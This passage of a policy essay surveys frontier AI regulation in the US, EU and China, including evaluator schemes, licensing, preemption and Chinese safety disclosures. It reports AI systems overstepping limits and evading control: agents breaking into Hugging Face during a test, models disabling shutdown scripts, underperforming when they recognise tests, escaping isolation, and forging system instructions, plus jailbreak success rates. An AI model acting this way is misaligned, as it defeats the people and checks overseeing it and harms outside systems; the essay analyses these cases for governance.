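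If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could release the model without penalty. If five developers each released four models that needed evaluation in a year, and CAISI could complete only 12 evaluations, eight of the 20 models would legally reach the public without a finished evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the general point that the requirement binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. A government that disliked regulation could weaken the requirement by cutting CAISI's budget.

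The institute also thinks liability for severe harms would give the other duties consequences. OpenAI accepts such liability in principle and rejects blanket immunity, but it doesn't say what standard of care a court should apply.

### Government examiners first

Anthropic and OpenAI began outside checks with private evaluators, and a government role may follow. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes the reverse order, starting with government examiners and adding private assessors later, because ARI sees no healthy market for independent assessment today.

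The examiners would judge whether a developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. Private assessors could eventually help with the first judgement, but ARI would always leave the second to the government because it affects what the next set of standards should require.

| Phase | Who examines each area of risk |
|---|---|
| One | The government |
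| Two | The government, and an approved private assessor that the developer chooses |
| Three | Two approved private assessors, one chosen by the developer and one by the government |

ARI lists five areas of risk, so with five developers, phase one would need 25 examinations in each round. Phase two would need 50, of which the government would still conduct 25. The government's workload would fall only in phase three, when it would still conduct some examinations in every area to maintain its staff's skills. Phase two is still useful as a trial of the private assessors. If a developer's chosen assessor kept finding fewer faults than the government did, the regulator would notice and could withdraw the assessor's approval.

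Several of ARI's rules address the conflicts of interest that arise when a company pays its own evaluator. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, no assessor could depend on one developer for too much of its revenue, and assessors would rotate. The minimum standards could become stricter but could not reduce the margin of safety. Developers would also file confidential reports on the automation of their AI research every quarter, and within four business days of any big change.

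The case for this sequence depends on whether the government can hire people skilled enough to do the work. METR and Apollo Research already have such people, while members of the industry's own standards group doubt that CAISI has enough resources. But there are only about five frontier developers, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent at that scale. Government examiners also answer to politicians, who may want to protect one developer or punish another. ARI would limit this danger by making an emergency order lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

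### Mandatory review without a voluntary stage

Other proposals would impose legal requirements before voluntary practice has developed. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes how it would work. Before releasing a powerful model, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to it, along with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check the model for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. As in OpenAI's plan, the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

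Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. This is convincing for weapons, where the knowledge needed to judge an answer may be secret, but less so for loss of control, where much of the evidence is in training records and most of the expertise is outside government.

A compulsory review could also speed up the science of testing. A developer that can't release a model without good evidence of its safety has a strong reason to pay for research into what counts as good evidence. But Amodei raised the concern in June that legislators who act before anyone has experience will regulate the wrong thing.

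One example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system slowed or shut down. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The break-in started inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. Congress could amend the bill to close this gap, which a voluntary rule could also have had.

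### Three bills in Congress

Three broader bills would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The table mostly follows *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and shows the bills as they stood on 4 December.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
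| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | A model must qualify for approval | The government sets standards that models must meet |
| Assessment | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block | The government can stop dangerous models | No release without approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |
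| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Status | Revision of a bill introduced in July | Newly introduced | Discussion draft |

The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte, gives the most detail about how private assessment would work. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers of developer. Everyone who trains a frontier model would publish reports on it. Large developers would also need a safety framework and an annual audit, and very large ones would give a licensed verifier continuous access to their records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days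 on a full one.

Verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the developer's safeguards. That test could be very permissive. Suppose a model is expected to bring $500 billion in benefits and has a 10 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. A verifier might give deaths more weight than money, but two verifiers could choose different weights and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

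The SAFE AI Act would come closest to pacing. It would let CAISI require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop them, and to maintain a minimum level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people, so if a model hacked a network, the network's owner could sue the developer.

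The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other provisions would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028. Amodei warned in September that a much more dangerous swarm of agents could appear within six to twelve months. Until the other provisions took effect, the government would have to rely mainly on emergency orders, without the evaluators who were supposed to supply the evidence for them.

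None of the three bills is law, and any that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. The next Congress should be more favourable. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Ending a filibuster takes 60 Senate votes, so a bill that every Democrat supported would need four Republican senators. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

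In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks four Republican senators could probably be persuaded, but that winning enough votes to override a veto could mean weakening the rules until they were of little use. He suggests passing popular measures separately or attaching them to must-pass bills. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection might pass that way, while the SAFE AI Act's limits on progress would be harder to pass.

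### Licensing without a licensing law

The federal government was already keeping models off the market before any of these bills existed. Trump's executive order of 2 June asked for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to a model up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, and Just Security explains that it could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority.

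However, officials could also use export controls to stop a release, and they used them against Anthropic ten days after the order. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. The ban helps explain why Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, since a company can't quickly check every user's nationality.

After that, in response to a request alone, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said this should not become the "long-term default" but was the best way to work with the administration towards a wider release.

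In October, the legal publication Lawfare called the outcome a de facto licensing system. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) had used the same description in June, when GPT-5.6 was awaiting government approval. The phrase fits because a developer that expects the government to shut down an unapproved model will seek approval even if no law requires it. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) agree with the description, which suggests that it isn't partisan.

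An ordinary licence has published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, so a developer can't know in advance what would get a model blocked. RANE's analysts worry that the interventions will slow American developers and help Chinese ones. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act would in effect put the system into law. The original FRONTIER Act would have restricted the system by making the act's own emergency orders the only way federal officials could limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

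In this case, a government could block a model before any shared standard existed for deciding when to do so. The staged proposals follow the opposite order, in which voluntary practice produces the standard and the law then enforces it. The episode shows that a government can act within days, but also that acting without criteria gives developers little guidance on making the next model safer.

### Europe's code of practice

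The European Union followed the staged order more closely. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, protect them from theft, assess and reduce the most serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, published in July 2025, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners.

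Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. A developer that follows the code can use it to show compliance, while one that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show compliance some other way. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with enforcement beginning in August 2026.

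Companies invented the safety framework for themselves, and their practice gave Europe a workable form for its rules. The code made the framework part of how companies meet a legal duty, and it also calls for independent outside evaluation in many cases. But each signatory still makes the hardest decision, how much risk is acceptable, subject to the regulator's scrutiny. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in America and abroad around publishing and implementing such frameworks.

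### The dispute over preemption

Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, largely determines whether reverse federalism can happen more than once. In June, OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt a strong version of the state laws and then preempt state rules on the same frontier risks. States would then be unable to improve the national standard their laws had produced. Lehane wrote in September that harmonising the laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place", which is hard to reconcile with the June plan unless Congress keeps updating the federal law.

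Earlier attempts at preemption offered the states less in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. The White House also intervened in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican, had written a frontier AI bill much like California's. In February the White House told the state senate's leader that the bill was "unfixable", and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a senator from his own party.

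In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a compromise draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined federal safety rules with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the freeze would also have covered a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call (2026) that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework so far in *Congress Should Do Something*, but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful on balance.

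Supporters of a single federal law argue that frontier AI is a national matter and that companies shouldn't have to satisfy fifty regulators. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, and only three states have frontier safety laws, so it is very little help in estimating the cost of those laws.

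Frontier developers face fewer conflicts between state laws than the number of bills suggests. California allows 15 days to report most incidents and New York allows 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. The laws would conflict only if one state forbade what another required, or if two states demanded incompatible audits. OpenAI's proposal for common audit standards would prevent incompatible audits while still letting a state ask for more.

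ARI would preempt state law only where a federal duty covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well. The revised FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act describe their proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This is a big change from the original FRONTIER Act in July, which would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. The change may also reduce support. Obernolte had not joined the revised bill, and companies have less reason to accept a federal law that states can add to.

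### Whether voluntary standards hasten or delay law

Voluntary practice has influenced what the laws contain. Developers wrote safety frameworks before California or the EU required them, and federal drafters then borrowed from the states. Voluntary practice also seems to make some rules easier to pass. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates, and that Congress could move quickly on them. Companies had already tried versions of all three. No developer has operated under an outside limit on its rate of progress, and only one of the three main bills contains one.

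New capabilities and accidents had more influence on the timing of the laws. Bullock dates the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced a model with unprecedented hacking skills. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI cited new capabilities, not its experience with voluntary standards, as its reason for supporting some California bills it had previously declined to endorse.

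The White House dropped its planned public-private regulator and left standards to the leading developers. This is some evidence that voluntary standards delay regulation, but the administration already disliked regulation and probably chose voluntary standards for that reason.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published their outline seven weeks after the companies signed the White House accord. In a letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026) on 16 September, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments as a step forward but said that transparency would keep falling short without binding standards. The accord could help Trump justify a veto of a bill, because he could point to audits that the companies had already promised.

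A weak law may delay a strong one more than a voluntary promise does, since Congress rarely returns quickly to a subject it believes it has settled. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, made this argument about the draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October. He thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it would arguably make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was. This is plausible because a statute that permits intervention only in extreme cases could take away powers that officials now use without clear limits. If the weak law also overrode state laws, California could not make up for its faults by passing something stronger, as it could if the federal law only set a minimum.

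## Chinese rules and Chinese developers

China regulated AI by law before its developers had safety policies, which is nearly the reverse of the order in the staged proposals. When American companies made their first promises to the White House in July 2023, the Chinese government already had two sets of binding rules in force and had just published a third. Chinese developers began making voluntary commitments in 2024, and the most detailed safety frameworks still come from American companies. China's laws mostly control what AI products show the public, and they require little that would prevent a catastrophe.

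### Registration before release

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the writing of all three sets of rules.

| Rules | In force since | What they cover | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic recommendation | March 2022 | Feeds, rankings and search results | Let users switch off personalised recommendations; register algorithms that can shape public opinion |
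| Synthetic content | January 2023 | Software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video | Verify users' identities; label material that could mislead people |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Chatbots and image generators offered to the public in China | Keep illegal content out of training data and answers; pass a security assessment and register if the service can shape public opinion |

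Registration works much like a licence for a public chatbot. The developer checks samples of its training data, tests the model on a large set of questions and sends the results to the CAC's office in its province. Officials there try the model themselves before the national office adds it to a public list, which had 302 entries by the end of 2024. China was reviewing chatbots before release almost three years before American officials began holding back models in June 2026.

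Chinese developers also have published criteria to meet, which American developers lacked in June. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out basic safety requirements for generative AI services. It is formally a recommended standard, but a developer that ignored it would probably struggle to register.

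These criteria suit content control better than catastrophic risk. The standard builds on a 2024 technical document that set a minimum refusal rate of 95 percent for questions a model should refuse. That rate may be good enough for political speech, but someone who wants help culturing a dangerous virus can keep rephrasing the question. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, 20 attempts have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one.

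The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so rules like these would not have required anyone to examine the model beforehand. The exemption makes sense if the main worry is what citizens read. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

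### Catastrophic risk in the guidance

Chinese officials discuss catastrophic risk mostly in non-binding documents. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, a national standards committee, writes under the CAC's guidance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea of losing control of AI to the framework's first edition, in September 2024, which described a future system that gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. The 2025 edition added the risk that terrorists could use a model to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

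新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. This was two days after Amodei published his three steps. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people may be unable to foresee or control how fast it develops. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, and broke out of isolation to attack real systems. These are similar to the incidents that persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown.

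Other parts of the framework deal with illegal content, biased training data and personal information. The Korean news site OhmyNews notes that TC260 also lists threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity, which rarely appear in American lists of frontier risks. Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. These differences limit what a shared standard could cover, since both countries could use a test for dangerous biology but not one for political loyalty.

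The framework makes promoting AI innovation the top priority, and SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, points out that it places no mandatory duties on developers of highly capable models. Chinese guidance can become binding quickly, though. Four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry out the framework, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by October 2025.

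China may regulate AI agents next. In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued a policy telling developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* says this is the first time China has systematically treated agents as a subject of regulation in their own right. Officials have also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. If the national standard covers internal tests, it could close the gap that the 2023 rules left.

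The government also wants to combine several kinds of checks. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that a researcher who presented version 3.0 described a system of company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Such a system would add outside checks to self-audits, and regulators would have the legal power that METR lacks at Anthropic. But an official from a CAC data centre admitted in the same report that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails.

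### What Chinese developers have promised and published

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks by early 2025, to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, is the only Chinese company on the list in FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*. The companies also promised transparency, but according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they could withhold commercially sensitive information if publishing it would do disproportionate harm, though they should still share more with governments.

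Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments that December, under China's AI Industry Alliance. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found them strikingly similar to the Seoul text. Both include promises to test models for severe threats, be open about what models can and can't do, and set up teams responsible for safety. Thirteen companies later signed the alliance's commitments on agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Chinese developers therefore seem willing to accept much the same wording as American developers, especially when a Chinese body asks them to.

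Chinese developers have published much less than American ones. At least 12 companies worldwide had a frontier safety framework by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists five developers with fuller frameworks, all of them American. The closest Chinese equivalent came in July 2025 from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Their framework sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. It gives Chinese companies a template but does not commit them to anything.

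The record on test results is similar. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021 and found published safety tests for only 3.6% of them.

| Published safety information | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A test result for that particular model | 31 | 3.6% |
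| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

These figures probably make the developers look more careless than they are. Companies may have tested models privately, as registration requires for public chatbots. The count also goes back to 2021, before such tests were common, and SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American companies. A better indication is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

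Some results come from outside testers. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models, as Anthropic's *2028* (2026) notes. CAISI judged Z.ai's more recent GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to such attacks than other Chinese open-weight models, but it still helped with software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but anyone with enough computing power can download these models and check its results.

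China also has its own testers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute with government ties, tested 15 models from three companies in July 2025 and has found serious risks in some Chinese models. Most of its published results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Customers therefore often can't tell which models failed.

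### Who hears about an accident

China's rules are stricter than American ones in some ways. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked no Chinese company in its top three, but its reviewers praised China's mandatory content labels and incident reports. They thought these requirements gave Chinese companies a stronger baseline of accountability than Western companies on some measures.

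However, the reports go to the authorities, and companies have no duty to publish them. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute doubts that the public would hear about a Chinese equivalent of the Hugging Face incident. He gives the example of Z.ai, which kept a public list of security holes its model had found in other people's software. Z.ai removed the list and now says it will publish such findings through state databases. A regulator can act on the reports it receives, but without publication, nobody outside the government can tell whether it did or whether the company reported everything.

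Some developers disclose a good deal in their technical papers. DeepSeek described a model that reached the code-sharing site GitHub after the company had denied it access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot said early versions of its Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the systems used to train it. None of the papers Colville read describes a model escaping from a properly secured test environment or damaging another organisation's systems. That is mildly reassuring, but each company chose what to disclose.

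### Catching up with open weights

Chinese developers are close behind the American leaders. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Both figures compare models that anyone can download with models that companies run on their own servers. They don't measure the gap between the two countries' best systems, because developers in both may have stronger unreleased models.

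The figures give a rough idea of how long the world has to prepare for a new danger. By Epoch AI's estimate, a model as capable as the Anthropic one that alarmed Washington in April would be free to download by October or November, although an average gap may not hold for an exceptional model. If American developers held each model for a 30-day review and Chinese developers did not, a three-month American lead in public models would shrink to about two months and stay there, because each later model would be delayed by the same 30 days.

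A developer that is behind its competitors has good commercial reasons to release its weights. American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China since October 2022, and a company with few chips can't serve many customers itself. If it publishes the weights, customers supply their own computing power. A foreign bank can also run the model without sending its data to China. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* traces China's open-weight industry to those controls and to the launch of ChatGPT a month later, which made Chinese developers ask how they could compete.

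Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, also defends open weights on security grounds, arguing that security comes from broad access, not from technological barriers, according to TechCentral. The Hugging Face incident supports his argument. The company used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. If only a few American companies decide who gets the best defensive tools, hospitals and power stations elsewhere may have to wait for them.

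The argument that broad access to models helps defenders is weaker where defence is slow. A company can use a model to find holes in its network and fix them before an attacker finds them, but a hospital with outdated software may take months to install fixes. Broad access helps even less against biological weapons, because developing a vaccine takes far longer than downloading a model. TC260 accepts in its framework that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't repair every copy.

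TC260 also objects to closed models, because one company sets the safeguards and outsiders can hardly audit them. This objection is fair, since anyone can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, and the developer can't redact the results. But the weights alone don't reveal how the company trained the model or what it does with unreleased versions.

Anthropic reported in May that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models proprietary. If that continues, they will release fewer dangerous models that can't be recalled, but foreign testers will lose their easiest way to examine Chinese AI.

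Few Chinese developers have an obvious reason to slow down. Tang has said that Z.ai's goal is superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Other Chinese experts want more caution. Zeng Yi, who directs a safety institute under Beijing's city government, wrote in a Communist Party newspaper on 30 September that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until it is certain that people can control it. Colville notes that this advice could conflict with the companies' need for quick results. Chinese leaders may still take it seriously, because the party couldn't control a system that no human can control. If they do, they can order their developers to comply.

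### Chips, copying and export lists

Chinese developers would risk more than lost time by joining an American-led scheme. The most obvious problem is computing power. Anthropic cites one estimate that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have only 4 percent of the total computing power of those Nvidia produces, and another that tighter American restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

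Those numbers make a shared limit on training hard to design. If each country cut its computing power by half, the ratio would still be 11 to 1, and Beijing would have agreed to preserve its disadvantage. If both accepted an absolute limit set at China's present level, the United States would give up about 91 percent of its computing power. Each government would probably call the other's preferred formula unfair.

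Beijing treats chip controls as a safety issue. TC260 lists foreign export controls among AI's inherent risks because they could cut off the supply of chips, software and services. In an article summarised in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accuses unnamed countries of using blacklists, technology controls and a monopoly over industry standards to hold others back in the name of national security. An official with this view will be suspicious of any standards that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write.

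On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. China called the accusations groundless. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

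If the American official is right, slower progress in the United States would also slow Chinese developers, because they would have less to copy. If distillation matters less than the official claims, they would keep catching up. The dispute also affects pacing by giving an accused company a reason to refuse evaluators. An evaluator with an employee's access to the training data could find the copied answers, and the company might fear that this evidence would lead to sanctions, however good its safety work was.

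China may soon restrict such access itself. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* explains that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through a website or an API. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. A foreign evaluator could therefore keep testing released models, but a Chinese developer might need its government's permission to give that evaluator unreleased weights or details of its training methods.

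### Rules written without China

Chinese state media reacted to Amodei's September essay with distrust. The Global Times said the plan's real purpose was to curb Chinese AI through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies, and argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI worldwide. A China Daily editorial, quoted in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, compared the coordination that Amodei and his rivals proposed to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

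Both newspapers speak for a state with an interest in weakening American companies, but some of their complaint is justified. Under Amodei's plan, democracies would coordinate before authoritarian governments join, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that China would get to discuss the rules only after others had settled them.

Beijing wants a different forum. A foreign ministry spokesman said in September that no single country or company could solve the problem and that the United Nations should play the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). TC260 also names the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China initiated, as a place to coordinate rules. It isn't clear that either could move quickly. A UN process is slow because every country has a voice, and American officials may see the Chinese-led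 organisation much as Chinese officials see SAFA.

Anthropic's *2028* argues for starting with democracies. It says that close competition pushes companies on both sides to release models without enough testing and makes governments afraid to regulate. In Anthropic's view, a lead of 12 to 24 months would give American developers time to be careful and improve the prospects of engaging China on safety. Anthropic also fears that the Chinese government would use the most advanced AI for repression and war. The company would profit if its Chinese competitors fell behind, but the model by Roussel and colleagues independently supports the argument about close races.

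It is hard to get the lead and the cooperation at the same time. The chip controls that are supposed to produce the lead are among the policies Beijing most resents. If Raschka's estimate of three months is roughly right, the lead has yet to appear, at least in public models. A large lead could make Beijing more willing to negotiate, or it could convince Chinese leaders that any agreement would make their weakness permanent.

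Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a closed group can't manage a global risk. An engineered virus would spread regardless of which governments had signed an agreement. Inspectors need access to the places where the danger arises, including those in countries they distrust, and countries are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Ryan points out that the nuclear powers built the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection system for rivals as well as friends. He admits that checking biology and software is harder, and that talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, but he takes this as a reason to start early.

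A coalition of democracies could still be useful if it developed tests that others were free to adopt and change. The American government's efforts so far are closer to what Beijing fears. In November, days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protect AI technology and its supply chains from hostile actors. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* says the pact is widely seen as a bloc that excludes China. The declaration could help protect model weights from theft, but it gives Chinese developers no reason to submit to American tests.

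### Ways for Chinese developers to take part

The most direct method is to make safety tests a condition for selling in the American market. Hassabis would apply his tests to frontier models of any origin, but TechCentral notes that he doesn't explain how an American body would compel DeepSeek or Z.ai to submit their models. The threat of exclusion is strongest against companies that want American customers. The rule could also apply to American cloud companies that host Chinese models. Since the weights are public, a host could submit a model for testing even if the developer refused. If the model failed, the host would have to stop offering it. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it, and the rule would have no force in other countries.

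Alternatively, each country could recognise the other's tests, much as aviation regulators accept one another's aircraft certificates. A Chinese developer would then deal with a Chinese tester and keep its secrets in China. A statement that the United States, China and 19 other economies signed in July 2026 provides a small basis for this. It supports open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC*, though the signatories would still have to decide what that phrase means. The United States and China could start with dangers that both describe in similar terms, such as agents that break out of tests.

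The testers would also need someone to act on their findings. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that no single American institution clearly controls model evaluation and release decisions, and that China has a parallel problem. If CAISI and a Chinese counterpart agreed that a model was too dangerous, they might still be unable to stop its release. Recognising each other's tests would also do little about altered copies of open-weight models, because passing a test with safeguards in place doesn't show that a model is safe without them. Testers would have to remove the safeguards themselves and test what the model could do.

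Chinese evaluators could work inside Chinese developers, as METR does at Anthropic. China has not proposed this, but The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards already allow developers to commission outside safety assessments. Several organisations could supply the evaluators. In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to other governments' safety institutes. Concordia AI started a new version of its risk-monitoring platform in July 2026 and reported that several models had crossed a key threshold (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China*).

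A Chinese evaluator could read training records without passing them to an American competitor. It could also examine an open-weight model before the weights were published, while a warning could still keep the model out of circulation. But foreign governments would doubt an evaluator that needed official approval to publish bad news, and CAICT's anonymous results would not reassure them. Chinese and American evaluators could build some trust by testing the same open-weight models separately and comparing results. If they kept finding the same faults, each would have more reason to believe the other about models it couldn't see. Even then, a government might tell its evaluators to be honest about ordinary models and lie about the most important one.

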